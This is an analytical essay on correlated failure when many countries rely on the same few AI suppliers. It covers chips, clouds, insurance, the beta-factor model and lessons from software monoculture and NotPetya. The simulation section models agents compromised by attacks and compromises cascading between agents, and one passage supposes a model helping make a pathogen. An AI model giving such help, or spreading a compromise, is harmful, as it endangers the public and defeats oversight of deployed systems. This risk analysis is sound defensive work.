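# Correlated failure when many countries depend on the same AI suppliers

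## How many countries come to rely on the same AI suppliers

Public services, companies and security agencies in many countries now use AI models from a few suppliers for part of their work. Suppliers are companies that train AI models and offer them to others. The best-known ones, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, are all American. Systems that depend on the same suppliers may start to fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent, which is called correlated failure. The question is whether sharing AI suppliers makes correlated failure across borders more likely or more damaging.

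Suppose a hospital in Portugal uses an AI model to summarise patients' notes before the morning round, a tax office in Kenya uses one to sort letters and draft replies, and a bank in Chile uses one to pick out payments that look like fraud. They bought their software from three different firms, but each program sends its text over the internet to the same model at the same supplier. If the model starts to drop details from long documents, a hospital summary might omit an allergy and the tax office might overlook a deadline, while the bank notices nothing because its payment records are short. Whether a fault affects one of them or all three depends partly on what they use the model for and partly on where in the supply chain the fault occurs.

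### From the chip to the screen

Chips are the bottom layer of the AI supply chain. Training a large model and running it for millions of users takes many thousands of specialised processors. The *AI Index Report 2026*, from Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI, puts Nvidia's share of the world's AI computing capacity at over 60%, with Google and Amazon supplying much of the rest. These companies design chips, but a single Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, makes almost every leading one, so a customer who avoids Nvidia usually still depends on TSMC. A disruption to chip production would take effect slowly. If the factories stopped tomorrow, chips already in place would keep running, and the hospital would face a shortage or higher prices long before its AI tools stopped working.

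Most customers rent computing power instead of buying chips. They rent it from a cloud company, which owns data centres and the software that shares the machines among customers. The United States hosts 5,427 data centres, more than ten times as many as any other country, according to Stanford HAI. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, estimates in *Hyperscalers control most compute* that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% at the start of 2024. These percentages are approximate because the data miss some owners. Most developers of the leading models also do not own the chips they use, according to Epoch AI's *Data on AI Chip Owners*. Two rival suppliers can therefore rent from the same cloud company, and a bank that keeps a second model in reserve may find that both models run in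 the same cloud.

The trained model comes next. It is a very large file of numbers called weights. In training, a program gives the model a huge amount of text, has it predict what comes next, and adjusts the weights to make later predictions slightly better. Further rounds teach it to follow instructions, use tools and refuse some requests. The file then normally stays unchanged until the supplier trains it again. The supplier runs copies on many machines, but every copy has the same weights, so the hospital, the tax office and the bank are all using the same model.

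Few companies can afford to make a state-of-the-art AI model. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost at hundreds of millions of dollars. That cost has grown about 3.5-fold a year since 2020, and if the trend continued, the largest training runs would cost more than $1 billion by 2027. Epoch AI lists models as notable for reasons such as performance, citations or number of users. Of the notable models from 2024, 64.5% came from the United States and 24.2% from China.

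The supplier safeguards the model with training or filters meant to stop it from giving harmful help, for instance with a cyberattack. Customers mostly use these safeguards as supplied. The hosted service receives each request, checks the customer's account, passes the text to an available machine and returns the answer. The supplier can also use this service to swap in a newly trained version, tighten a filter or rewrite the standing instructions that the model reads before each request, without any action by customers. Customers can often stay on an older version until the supplier retires it.

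The three customers differ only in the top layer, the application. For each customer, a different software firm wrote the instructions, connected the model to a different kind of record, and decided when a person has to check the result. Nurses will catch the missing allergy only if they still compare each summary with the chart, which they may have stopped doing after a year of good summaries.

### Hosted and open-weight models

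The model in the example is hosted, which means it runs on computers the supplier controls. The supplier can repair it or make it worse for everybody in an afternoon. The supplier can also switch it off, or the service can simply stop, as in the outages of September 2026.

An open-weight model is one whose files anyone can download and run. If the Portuguese hospital runs one on its own machines, nobody abroad can turn it off, and updates take effect only if the hospital installs them. However, nobody can recall the model either. If someone finds a dangerous flaw, the developer can publish a corrected file, but every existing copy keeps the flaw until its owner installs the correction.

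Downloading a model does not remove the correlation. A thousand hospitals that download the same model share its weights and any flaws in them, just as a thousand customers of one hosted model do. But the hospitals no longer share an operator, and their models need not all change at the same time.

### How few suppliers, and where

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a paper on insurance, states that over 80% of deployments depend on three model providers. The paper takes this figure from another source, and "deployments" could cover anything from a toy chatbot to a bank's payment system, so the figure is better treated as a rough indication than as a measurement.

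Surveys of large companies also suggest reliance on a few suppliers. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), an investor in OpenAI, asked 100 executives at companies with at least $500 million in yearly revenue which models they used. The Decoder's *OpenAI still leads enterprise AI but Anthropic is gaining fast* reports that 78% had OpenAI's models in production and 44% had Anthropic's, and that OpenAI received about 56% of all spending on models. The executives expected that share to fall to 53% in 2026, with Anthropic and Google at 18% each. a16z's own write-up, *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the enterprise AI arms race*, compares these answers with a panel of about 1,000 companies from the data firm Yipit, which put OpenAI at about 85% and Anthropic at about 55%.

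At least 22% of the companies in the survey must use both suppliers, since the two shares, 78% and 44%, add up to 122%. These companies may use the second supplier's model as a backup when the first one fails. But it may also be that the programmers use one supplier and the legal department the other, in which case a failure at either supplier would leave one of those departments without a backup.

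Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* gives an October 2026 estimate, based on customs records, that 72% of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10% to China, including chips made in China. That same month, Epoch AI estimated that the AI revenue of China's six leading AI firms was about 10% of the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic.

The Chinese share of computing is less certain. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer*, from Epoch AI, puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. That figure excludes smuggled chips, which may make up roughly a third of China's total by Epoch AI's median estimate. It also groups chips by owner, whereas the customs estimate groups them by the country where they ended up. *Relative AI Computational Power* (2026), from the bank MUFG, put China's share at 15% and the United States' at 75% in February.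 The American share is therefore near three quarters in both estimates by country, while estimates of the Chinese share differ by a factor of three, depending on who is counting and what they count.

MUFG put the European Union below 5%. Euronews' *Can Europe's tech firms really replace Amazon, Google and Microsoft?* (2026) reported in November that the Union's own cloud companies are growing but are still far smaller than the three American companies. In June, the European Commission had proposed a package of laws to reduce the dependence, aiming to triple the Union's data centre capacity within five to seven years. TechRound quotes Commission president Ursula von der Leyen as arguing that the Union "cannot afford to depend on others" for the technology behind its hospitals and energy grids.

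Europe is a wealthy example of dependence on foreign AI suppliers. *Programmable Sovereignty* (García-Herrero and Dutta, 2026) uses the term "N-2 problem" for the wider pattern, in which every country except the United States and China depends on one or both of them for AI. That group includes Kenya, Chile and Portugal.

### Everyday use and critical systems

Almost all of these numbers describe general use, meaning who pays for models, who opens a chatbot and who owns the machines. In their February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues counted at least 700 million weekly users of the leading systems, with more than half the population using them in some countries and probably under 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. But most of those people could manage without a chatbot for a day, for example by writing their own emails.

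A critical system is one whose failure quickly harms many people, such as a hospital, payment, power or defence system. There is little public information about how these systems use AI. Market share shows how many organisations send requests to a supplier, but not whether a tax office, for example, only drafts letters with the model or lets it decide refunds, or whether anyone there still knows how to do the work by hand. According to Bengio and colleagues, even developers and regulators find it hard to see all the applications that a given model supports.

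Insurers have a commercial reason to find out, but they do not seem to know either. Trout and colleagues describe the risk from AI agents, systems that plan and act with little human oversight, as "largely unpriced and invisible". Most of the insurers' exposure is in cyber and liability policies that do not mention AI. Nearly half of the underwriters surveyed at Lloyd's, the London insurance market, thought their customers managed AI risk adequately, but only one in five businesses reported a mature way of governing autonomous agents.

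Dependence on shared suppliers is even harder to measure in defence and intelligence, where many of the most sensitive installations are classified. Any confident estimate of how many hospitals or power companies would stop if one supplier did is a guess, including the claim that few would.

### Single points of failure

The usual reference for this concern is the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which over 100 experts helped to produce, with advisers nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. Bengio and colleagues argue there that widespread reliance on a small number of models creates single points of failure, meaning parts whose failure brings down everything that depends on them. A few models, mostly American and Chinese, underlie applications in healthcare, finance and education that together affect billions of users. A single vulnerability in one of these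 models can affect every application built on it and cause harm in several sectors at once.

They also suggest that models from different developers may share weaknesses, because separately developed systems seem to process information in similar ways. If so, using a second supplier gives less protection than it appears to. They expect repairs to be hard once a model is in wide use, since a fix disrupts the operations that depend on it.

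The passage describes a mechanism but doesn't estimate how often such failures happen or how large they get. The phrase "can propagate" would be accurate even if nearly every application caught the fault. The point about repairs is also less clear-cut. Changing a hosted model may well disrupt its users, but the supplier can make the change in one place, whereas nobody can patch ten thousand downloaded copies.

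### Sovereign AI for sale

Governments have noticed this dependence and are trying to address it under the name "AI sovereignty". Brookings' *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (2026) defines the term loosely, as a spectrum of strategies for increasing a country's ability to make its own decisions about critical AI infrastructure. Companies have been quick to sell to this demand, and American companies are among the most eager.

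In *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings*, published by Stanford HAI in July, Meinhardt, Pava and colleagues (2026) examine what the buyers get, using public announcements from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon's cloud business AWS, and OpenAI. They found that, as of June 2026, Nvidia was behind "AI factories", computing centres that it designs and equips as a package, in 25 countries. OpenAI had 18 national partnerships under way, six of them purely about education. They conclude that these products "often reconfigure, rather than eliminate, dependence" on the companies that sell them.

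Cloud services are one example of reconfiguring. In the lightest version, the American company still runs everything but adds controls. Microsoft, for instance, lets customers keep their encryption keys outside its cloud so it cannot read their data. Microsoft and AWS have also promised to fight in court any order to suspend their services in Europe. Meinhardt and colleagues interpret this promise as an implicit admission that the controls do not put customers beyond the reach of American law.

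France has gone a step further with S3NS, a company controlled by the French defence group Thales that runs a cloud on Google's technology. Having a French operator is meant to block foreign legal demands for data. Defence and critical infrastructure customers can buy a cloud with no connection to the American company's global network, and sometimes none to the internet. The study does not map where these disconnected systems are, because so little about them is public.

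These arrangements protect against some failures but not others. A disconnected cloud should keep running when the supplier's main service goes down, and a French operator may keep French records out of reach of a foreign court. But S3NS still inherits any bugs in the Google software it runs, and moving an OpenAI model into a data centre on national soil does not change its weights. OpenAI's partner countries can adapt its models to local languages and needs, but they cannot inspect or modify the underlying systems.

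Every smaller national company that Meinhardt and colleagues reviewed also relies on something foreign, whether Nvidia's designs, TSMC's factories, Microsoft's cloud or another country's model. Sovereign Australia AI runs on Nvidia chips. The most common way to build a model for a local language is still to adapt an American open-weight one. How independently such national models would fail is a separate question.

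Stanford HAI has taken money from Nvidia, Google, Microsoft and AWS, and one of the four authors consults for Google. These ties are a reason to look more closely at the advice that governments will need to accept certain dependencies on American providers. They give little reason to distrust the main finding, which is awkward for all four companies. The counts also rest on announcements, and announced projects don't always go ahead. OpenAI, for example, has already shelved its data centre project in Britain.

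Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo that draws on a June 2026 workshop, lists dependency, market concentration and geopolitical subordination as the main drivers of the sovereignty debate in many middle powers and emerging economies. When the US government blocked access to Anthropic's Fable model that month, the reaction abroad was mostly about Washington's "kill switch". Large cyberattacks and other cross-border dangers have not been central to the debate. Governments have sought protection against being cut off, but that does not protect them from faults in the models they buy.

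## What correlated failure means and when it makes things worse

A supplier can fail many countries at once by cutting them off or by selling them all products with the same fault. These failures start and spread in different ways, and several similar-sounding terms describe different parts of the problem.

Failures are correlated when they coincide more often than they would by chance. Suppose the AI tools at the hospital in Portugal and the tax office in Kenya each fail on one day in 100. If the failures are independent, they will coincide on about one day in 10,000, or once in 27 years. If they coincide twice a year, they are correlated, whatever the cause.

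Several systems can fail together because of a common cause, a single fault or event that affects them all. If a model starts to drop details from long documents, a hospital using it may miss an allergy and a tax office may miss a deadline, although neither affects the other. The cause can also be non-technical. Trout and colleagues give the example of a court ruling that widens liability for AI and so raises many companies' possible losses at once.

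In a cascade, one failure causes the next. When a supplier's service stops, its customers' software may switch to a second supplier, and the extra requests may overload that supplier, which would otherwise have kept running. Spare capacity helps prevent this kind of failure, but not failures caused by a fault that both suppliers already have.

A single point of failure is a part of a system, whereas a common cause is an event. For example, if every request to a hosted model must pass through a program that checks the customer's account, that program is a single point of failure, even if it runs for ten years without an error.

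Systemic risk is the risk that so much fails at once that the parts still working cannot make up for it. If one bank in Chile cannot process payments, its customers can use another bank's card, but that doesn't work if most of the country's banks lose their payment systems on the same morning.

Some definitions of systemic risk are narrower. According to *A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives*, the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, describes it as a chain reaction in which one party's default makes others default. *Toward a framework for systemic multi-hazard and multi-risk assessment and management* notes that researchers on natural hazards also look mainly at risks that spread from one element to another. These definitions fit cascades, but a shared AI model can bring down twenty systems without anything spreading between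 them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) allow for both cascades and shared causes. They also distinguish "systemic" risk from "systematic" risk, which in finance means a risk that many parties share, so diversification can't remove it. A systematic risk becomes systemic only if it is large enough to overwhelm the whole system.

### Twenty countries

Suppose twenty countries each face a 2% chance per year of a serious AI failure. The 2% figure is invented, but the comparison does not depend much on it.

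Consider twenty countries that each have their own supplier, where each supplier has an independent 2% chance of failing in a given year. The chance that none fails that year is 0.98^20, or about 67%, so the chance of at least one failure is about 33%. The chance that all twenty fail in the same year is 0.02^20, or about 1 in 10^34.

If all twenty instead share one supplier whose failures affect every customer, the chance of at least one failure drops to 2%, and the chance that all twenty fail rises to 2%. The two chances are equal because any failure now affects all twenty.

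The expected number of failed countries is 0.4 per year in both cases (20 × 0.02), but the variance, which is the average squared distance from the expected number, is 0.39 with separate suppliers and 7.84 with a shared one, a factor of twenty. With separate suppliers, at least one country fails in about a third of years, and at most two fail in more than 99% of years. With a shared supplier, all 20 fail together in one year out of 50, on average, and none fail in the other 49.

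Years without a failure are also hard to interpret. Over two decades, the separate suppliers would produce about eight failures, enough to learn something about what goes wrong. The shared supplier has a 67% chance of having none in that time, and its clean record would look the same whether its true yearly risk was 2% or 0.1%.

### Partly shared failures

Real suppliers lie somewhere between these extremes. Reliability engineers describe such cases with the beta-factor model, which they use for backup equipment such as two pumps that can stand in for each other. In this model, a fraction β (beta) of each unit's failures has a common cause and disables all the units together, as when a technician sets both pumps wrongly. The remaining fraction, 1 − β, occurs independently in each unit.

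For the twenty countries, the yearly chance of a common-cause failure is β × 2%, and the chance of a separate failure in any one country is (1 − β) × 2%. Twenty separate failures in one year practically never happen, so the chance that all twenty countries fail in the same year is roughly β × 2%. If β is 10%, that is 0.2%, or once in 500 years. If β is 1%, it is once in 5,000 years, which is still far more often than if all failures were independent. Anyone who multiplies small probabilities to show that twenty systems will never fail together assumes that β is exactly zero.

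The model makes the crude assumption that a common cause hits either every country or none. A fault in handling long documents would affect the hospital and the tax office but not the bank, so real common causes will often cause failures in eight or twelve countries out of twenty. A full analysis would need a separate probability for each number of countries failing together, and nobody has the data to estimate those probabilities for AI.

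### The break-even calculation

A larger variance is not bad in itself. If harm is proportional to the number of countries hit, expected harm depends only on how likely each country's supplier is to fail, not on whether the failures happen together. For twenty countries, sharing a supplier with a 1.9% yearly risk of failure is then better than using twenty separate suppliers with a 2% risk each.

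At the same risk of failure, sharing a supplier causes more harm on average if harm grows faster than the number of countries affected. Suppose harm grows with the square of that number, so that one failure does 1 unit of harm, two do 4 and twenty do 400. Twenty countries with separate suppliers, each with a 2% yearly risk of failure, then suffer an average of 0.55 units a year in total (the variance in the number of failures, 0.39, plus the square of the mean, 0.4²). A shared supplier with the same 2% risk causes an average of 8 units a year, which is 2% of 400. To break even, the shared supplier's yearly risk would have to fall by a factor of about 14, to 0.138%, or from one failure in 50 years to one in about 725.

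For n countries that each have a yearly risk p, the required factor is n / (1 + (n − 1)p). Here that is 20 / 1.38, or about 14.5. The factor gets closer to the number of countries as failures become rarer.

The requirement is much lower if only some failures have a common cause. The last column below shows how many times as reliable the partly shared arrangement must be to match twenty independent suppliers.

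| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | At least one country fails | All twenty fail | Variance | Reliability needed if harm grows with the square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 33% | practically never | 0.39 | equal |
| 10% | 31% | 0.2% | 1.12 | 2.2 times |
| 50% | 19% | 1% | 4.08 | 7.6 times |
| 100% | 2% | 2% | 7.84 | 14 times |

A supplier with twice the safety budget of its smaller rivals might plausibly be 2.2 times as reliable, but it is much less likely to be 14 times as reliable. The case for or against sharing a supplier therefore depends heavily on β, so experiments that measure how often different models make the same mistakes are directly relevant.

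How reliable a shared supplier must be depends just as much on how harm grows with the number of countries that fail at once. If harm grows with the power of 1.5 of that number instead of with its square, a fully shared supplier needs to be only about 4 times as reliable as separate ones. But suppose neighbours can fully cover for up to four failed countries, so that harm begins with the fifth. Five or more countries would fail together about once in 26,000 years with separate suppliers and once in 50 years with a shared one, so the shared supplier would have to be roughly 500 times as reliable.

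Sharing a supplier can also be safer, when harm grows more slowly than the number of countries where the AI fails. If a model in one country helps a group make a pathogen that spreads around the world, a second failure elsewhere adds little harm. The risk then depends mostly on the chance of at least one failure, which is 33% with separate suppliers and 2% with a shared one. Anyone mainly worried about a single irreversible disaster should therefore prefer a shared supplier, even though failures would be correlated.

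*Individual versus systemic risk and the Regulator's Dilemma* (Beale, Rand and colleagues, 2011) describes a similar trade-off in banking. A bank lowers its own chance of failure by spreading its money over many kinds of assets. But if all banks spread their money in the same way, a loss that causes one to fail may cause the others to fail too. Making individual banks safer may therefore make the financial system more dangerous, according to Harvard Gazette's *A plan for better banking* (2011). The best distribution of assets depends on how much extra weight the regulator gives to several banks failing at once, much as the choice of AI supplier depends on how steeply harm grows with the number of simultaneous failures.

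### What makes harm grow faster

Correlated failure most clearly makes things worse when countries share repair crews. Suppose one team of specialists can restore one country's systems per week. If systems in 20 countries fail at widely separated times, each country is down for one week, for a total of 20 weeks of lost service. If they all fail on the same day, the first country waits one week, the second two and the last 20, for a total of 210 weeks. The total for n countries is n(n + 1)/2, which grows roughly with the square of n.

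The queue exists only because each country needs its own repair. If the fault lies in a hosted model and the supplier can correct it in one place, all twenty countries recover in the same week and the total is 20 again. But somebody still has to find and undo the damage the model has already done to local records in every hospital. The queue also remains for open-weight models, because each owner must replace its own copy. The way a supplier delivers its model therefore affects both how likely a failure is and how fast harm grows.

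Correlated failure also makes it harder to get help from neighbours. A hospital without working records can send urgent patients to another hospital nearby, and a power company can buy electricity from across the border. These arrangements work because the neighbour is usually unaffected. They fail when the neighbour has the same problem and, less visibly, when twenty countries have all planned to rely on the same neighbour.

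In *Artificial Intelligence*, lecture slides for a course on financial stability, the economist Jon Danielsson (2026) argues that the state of the system when a shock arrives matters more than the size of the shock. A cyberattack on a bank is a costly nuisance on a calm day. On 1 October 2008, shortly after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed, the same attack would have come when officials were already in emergency meetings and bank staff were busy looking for cash. A missing payment would have looked like a sign that the bank was broke. Danielsson adds that an attacker can wait for such a moment. He reasons from past crises and does not measure how much worse the harm would be, but the mechanism also applies outside finance.

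Shared models can also make the harm worse by leading users to respond in the same way. If banks running the same model see the same danger and sell at the same time, few buyers are left, and prices fall further than the danger justifies. Danielsson notes that supervisors who use the same model will miss the same risks as the banks, and may take everyone's agreement as evidence that there is no problem.

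The reaction to a failure can add to the damage. Trout and colleagues suggest that an AI disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost the United States several trillion dollars in lost output if insurers withdrew cover and companies stopped adopting AI. The trillions are a worst case, and the lead author works for a company that sells AI insurance, but they cite a real precedent. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the market for terrorism insurance collapsed, which halted large building projects and grounded airlines until the government stepped in.

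Many harms grow only in proportion to the number of failures. Twenty tax offices that send out clumsy letters do about twenty times the harm of one, because a delay in Kenya does not lengthen the queue in Chile. Similarly, an hour without a chatbot is no worse for each user when more users lose access. Failures in the same year but months apart also do not compete for the same crews or for help from neighbours. The case against a shared supplier is therefore strongest for critical systems that rely on outside help when they fail, and weak for most of the everyday use that market shares measure.

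### Why insurers hold back

Insurance is a good test of these ideas because insurers lose money if they misjudge correlation. Suppose an insurer has 10,000 customers, each with a 1% chance per year of losing $1 million. It expects 100 claims a year, totaling $100 million. If the losses are independent, the number of claims will nearly always fall between 70 and 130, so the insurer can charge each customer a little over $10,000 and keep a modest reserve. If all the losses come from one upstream fault, it pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. The expected cost per customer is still $10,000, but the insurer needs access to $10 billion, and most customers would refuse to pay what that costs.

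This is why insurers can bear one large loss more easily than thousands of medium ones at once. *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (Leung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon, who told the Financial Times that insurers may be able to absorb a very large AI loss at a single customer. But they cannot readily price a mistake by an AI supplier that produces "a systemic, correlated, aggregated risk" across many customers.

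Insurers do cover hurricanes, which also damage thousands of houses in a day. Leung and colleagues identify two differences between hurricanes and AI failures. A hurricane starts outside the insured system, and its damage rises with something measurable, such as wind speed. An AI failure may begin with an update that makes a model invent facts in response to one type of question, with a security hole, or with a regulator's order to withdraw the model. None of these has a measurement, like wind speed, that tracks the damage. Insurers can also balance houses in Florida against houses in Norway, but AI customers in both places may use the same model.

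Leung and colleagues then assess an upstream AI failure against six conditions that a risk should meet before private insurers will cover it. The failure is random enough, and customers cannot cause it on purpose. Its probability can be only partly assessed, because suppliers publish reports on past incidents but there are few of them. The largest possible loss has no clear limit. The losses are not independent, and customers would not pay a premium high enough to cover the worst case.

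They overstate one point when they write that every customer of the failed model suffers at the same time "by construction". The fault with long documents, for example, would not affect the bank. Trout and colleagues, who otherwise share the concern, name two things that weaken the correlation. Each supplier runs several families of models with different weaknesses, and most application developers keep a backup from another supplier. A backup protects well against outages, but it protects against faults only to the extent that the two suppliers' models fail differently.

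So far, insurers have mostly avoided the risk. Trout and colleagues report that insurers exclude large outages at AI suppliers and cap policies at tens of millions of dollars. Since 1 January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard clauses from the data firm Verisk that exclude some generative AI losses from general liability policies. Using companies' public statements, Leung and colleagues compared 55 AI-related threats with 26 insurance products and exclusions, and found no product that covers losses adding up across many insurers' customers.

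Another arrangement, in principle, is a catastrophe bond, whose investors lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. The bond must have a trigger that all parties can observe, but an outage at a supplier may be a poor measure of its customers' losses. Governments could also promise to pay for losses above a certain limit, as the United States does for terrorism, but Leung and colleagues expect little political support for that until a large loss has happened.

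The insurers' caution shows that people with money at stake take the correlation seriously. But they exclude the risk because they cannot estimate it, so their caution is weak evidence of how large the correlation is. Leung and colleagues say that a major failure at a supplier that caused widespread losses without much disruption to the insurance market would suggest they had overrated the problem.

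### A simulation with 256 agents

Nagaraj and Lee, who work at the US Federal Reserve but write in their own names, estimate the value of independence by simulating AI agents that handle customer service for a financial firm. Each session has up to twelve steps at which an agent could do harm. In 3% of sessions, an attack pushes the agent into a dangerous state. The chance of a harmful financial action at each step then rises from 0.4% to 18%, the share of the damage that staff can undo falls from 85% to 25%, and each mistake reaches 2.5 times as far.

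They calculate how much money a firm would need per agent to cover its recoverable financial losses in 99% of cases. A firm with one agent needs $2,245. With 256 independent agents, large losses from a few are offset by small losses from the rest, and the figure falls to $153 per agent. If the 256 agents share a base model, the figure is $782, about five times as much as for independent agents. The expected loss is only $59 per agent.

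In the simulation, each agent's exposure to attack combines a random draw shared by all agents with a draw of its own, giving any two agents a correlation of 0.55. Nagaraj and Lee chose that value and stress that all their numbers are illustrative. The simulation therefore shows what follows if sharing a model produces a correlation of 0.55, but experiments on real models are needed to find out whether it does. The comparison also gives the shared model the same failure rate as the independent ones, so it leaves out any advantage the shared model might have in reliability.

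According to the paper's summary, agents on a shared model get essentially no benefit from being many. That overstates the result, because $782 is about a third of $2,245. The benefit would disappear entirely only if the correlation were 1.

But the part that remains does not go away in a larger group, which they prove in a simpler model that resembles the beta factor. In that model, each agent's harm is the sum of a common shock and its own separate fault. As the group grows, the separate faults average out but the common shock remains. For the twenty countries with β at 10%, the common failure has a 0.2% chance of happening each year, so it occurs in one in five of the worst 1% of years. In those worst years, it knocks out an average of 20% of the countries, compared with 0.2% over all years. Adding another hundred countries that depend on the same supplier would leave both percentages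 unchanged.

Checks on individual agents can miss correlated failure completely. When Nagaraj and Lee raised the correlation from 0.55 to 0.80, no session broke the limits they had set for individual sessions, because each was as risky as before. A regulator who inspects hospitals one at a time could miss correlated failure in the same way.

They also model cascades, in which one compromised agent compromises others. If each agent can reach ten others and passes a compromise on to each with a probability of 8%, it infects 0.8 others on average, and the outbreak dies out. At 15% the average is 1.5, and an outbreak that takes hold reaches about 58% of a large group. Outbreaks become abruptly larger once the average passes one. Dividing the agents into isolated blocks contains an outbreak that starts in one place, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can start one in every block.

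Using different base models may lower the chance that a compromise passes from one agent to the next, but it does not always make failures independent. In another version of the model, every agent has a different base model and there is no common shock, yet failures still become correlated because the agents copy one another more closely when conditions are bad.

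## What earlier failures of widely shared software show

Nobody has enough data to say how often AI failures in different countries have a common cause, but ordinary software has a longer record. Security specialists have argued since at least 2003 about whether it is dangerous for most of the world to run the same programs, and several large failures since then have provided evidence.

### The case against Microsoft

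In September 2003, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that Microsoft's dominance endangered society. Windows had accounted for 94% of the consumer operating software sold in the United States the year before. The specialists called this a monoculture, where most users rely on the same product or on close copies of it. The word comes from farming, where one disease can destroy a whole crop of a single variety.

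The report argues that because power, food distribution, air traffic control and banking all need networked computers, an attack that disables enough computers disables those services too. Attackers also don't have to buy computing power, because they can take over other people's machines. The report estimated that the number of networked computers was growing by 50% a year, mostly in homes and offices where nobody knew much about security.

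Two kinds of attack could then harm a whole society. An attacker could target something unique and indispensable, such as flight control, but there are few such targets and governments know which ones to guard. Or an attack could spread from machine to machine without anyone controlling it, as the worms Nimda and Slammer had already done. Worms are programs that copy themselves from one computer to the next, and these two spread fast because nearly every computer they reached had the same flaws.

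The most important lesson for AI is that a spare computer protects against a random fault, such as a broken disk, but not against a worm if the spare has the same flaw as the computer it replaces. Only a different kind of computer helps against the worm. In terms of the beta-factor model, identical spares protect against independent failures but not common-cause ones.

Geer and colleagues also argued that Microsoft had tied its office programs and browser tightly to Windows, which made it hard for customers to leave and made the code larger and more complicated. Microsoft's systems had four to six times as much code as its competitors' did. They expected 15 to 35 times as many flaws, based on a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of the amount of code. Patching couldn't keep up, since Microsoft had issued 39 mandatory patches by mid-September, about one every six days, and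 some repairs created new flaws. When the Slammer worm struck, the patch for it was six months old, but many machines still lacked it.

"CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" concluded that no operating system should run on more than half of the computers in a government or a critical industry, a rule that it said "would moot monoculture risk".

The weakest premise is the estimate of 15 to 35 times as many flaws, which comes from multiplying code volume by a rule of thumb, not from counting flaws. The publisher was also not neutral, since the Computer & Communications Industry Association is a trade group that had warned about software monopolies during the American antitrust case against Microsoft. But the point about spare computers holds regardless of who published it or how many flaws Windows had.

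The benefit of the 50% rule is overstated. In the earlier example, twenty countries each face a 2% yearly risk, and harm grows with the square of the number hit. Splitting them evenly between two suppliers instead of one cuts the average harm from 8 units a year to about 4, but it raises the chance that at least ten countries fail together from 2% to about 4%, because a failure at either supplier can take down ten.

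### Which attacks diversity stops

Bruce Schneier, one of the seven, revisited the argument in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010) and found three problems with it. First, computers with the same operating system still had different firewalls, antivirus programs and patches, and the Storm worm had infected between 1 and 10 million of more than a billion possible victims, at most about 1%. Second, diversity takes money and expertise, and one system that experts have locked down may be safer than two that less expert staff look after. Third, two systems provide far less diversity than the hundreds of potato varieties that protect South American farmers from blight.

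Within weeks of the original report, RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) had made the related complaint that a company that adds a second operating system gives its staff a second list of flaws to watch.

Kenneth Birman and Fred Schneider, two computer scientists at Cornell University, wrote the most careful reply, *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context* (2009), in which they called the usual view of monocultures oversimplified and misleading. They had studied the question for the US Air Force, which wanted all its new desktop computers to run almost exactly the same software. Their workshop report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider, 2008), sorts attacks by who introduced the weakness they exploit.

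A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how a computer was set up, such as installing a program with a security hole. A monoculture defends well against these attacks because experts can prepare one setup carefully and copy it to every machine. If staff instead set up a thousand machines separately and get each one right 99% of the time, at least one will almost certainly be wrong.

A technology attack exploits a mistake in the software itself. Geer and colleagues had this kind of attack in mind, and the Cornell report also concludes that a monoculture makes it worse.

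A trust attack works because computers inside an organisation trust one another more than they trust outsiders. Diversity helps the attacker, who needs a flaw in only one kind of system to get in. If each kind has a 2% chance of containing such a flaw, a network with five kinds has an almost 10% chance of containing at least one. Once inside, the intruder can use the trust between the machines to reach the rest.

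Attackers prefer the easiest method, which in 2007 was probably exploiting bad configuration. The report therefore advised the Air Force to go ahead with its monoculture, but to expect attackers to turn to flaws in the software once easier methods stopped working. It recommended preparing for this with automated diversity. Windows Vista, for instance, arranged its memory differently on each machine, so an attack that expected to find something at a particular place in memory would usually crash the program instead of taking it over. This defence works only some of the time, and when it does work it prevents a break-in by causing an outage, which is a bad result for a hospital that needs its computers to stay on.

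The advice depends on configuration attacks being the most common kind, and Schneider's report says nobody at the workshop had the data to confirm that. The distinction between configuration and technology is still useful for AI. A tax office that gives its AI tool access to too many records has a configuration problem, and a standard setup from a competent supplier would help. A flaw in the model is a technology problem, and AI is worse off than Windows in this respect because nothing randomizes the weights from one customer to the next.

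### NotPetya

On 27 June 2017, malicious software called NotPetya began destroying data on Windows computers in Ukraine. The attackers, whom the American and British governments later identified as the Russian military, had broken into the company behind M.E.Doc, a program that many Ukrainian businesses used for their taxes. They sent NotPetya through M.E.Doc's update service, so the first victims were infected when they installed an update from a supplier they trusted.

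NotPetya spread inside a company's network in two ways. It exploited a Windows flaw on machines that lacked Microsoft's March 2017 patch. It also collected passwords from the memory of infected computers and used them to log in to others, including fully patched ones. It was therefore both a technology attack and a trust attack, and a company could lose most of its network because of a single unpatched machine.

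NotPetya spread from Ukraine through international companies with offices there. The shipping company Maersk, the drugmaker Merck and the delivery company TNT lost systems in many countries. The malware displayed a ransom demand, but paying did not restore the data. American officials put the total damage at about $10 billion. Maersk estimated its losses at up to $300 million and reinstalled around 4,000 servers and 45,000 PCs in ten days.

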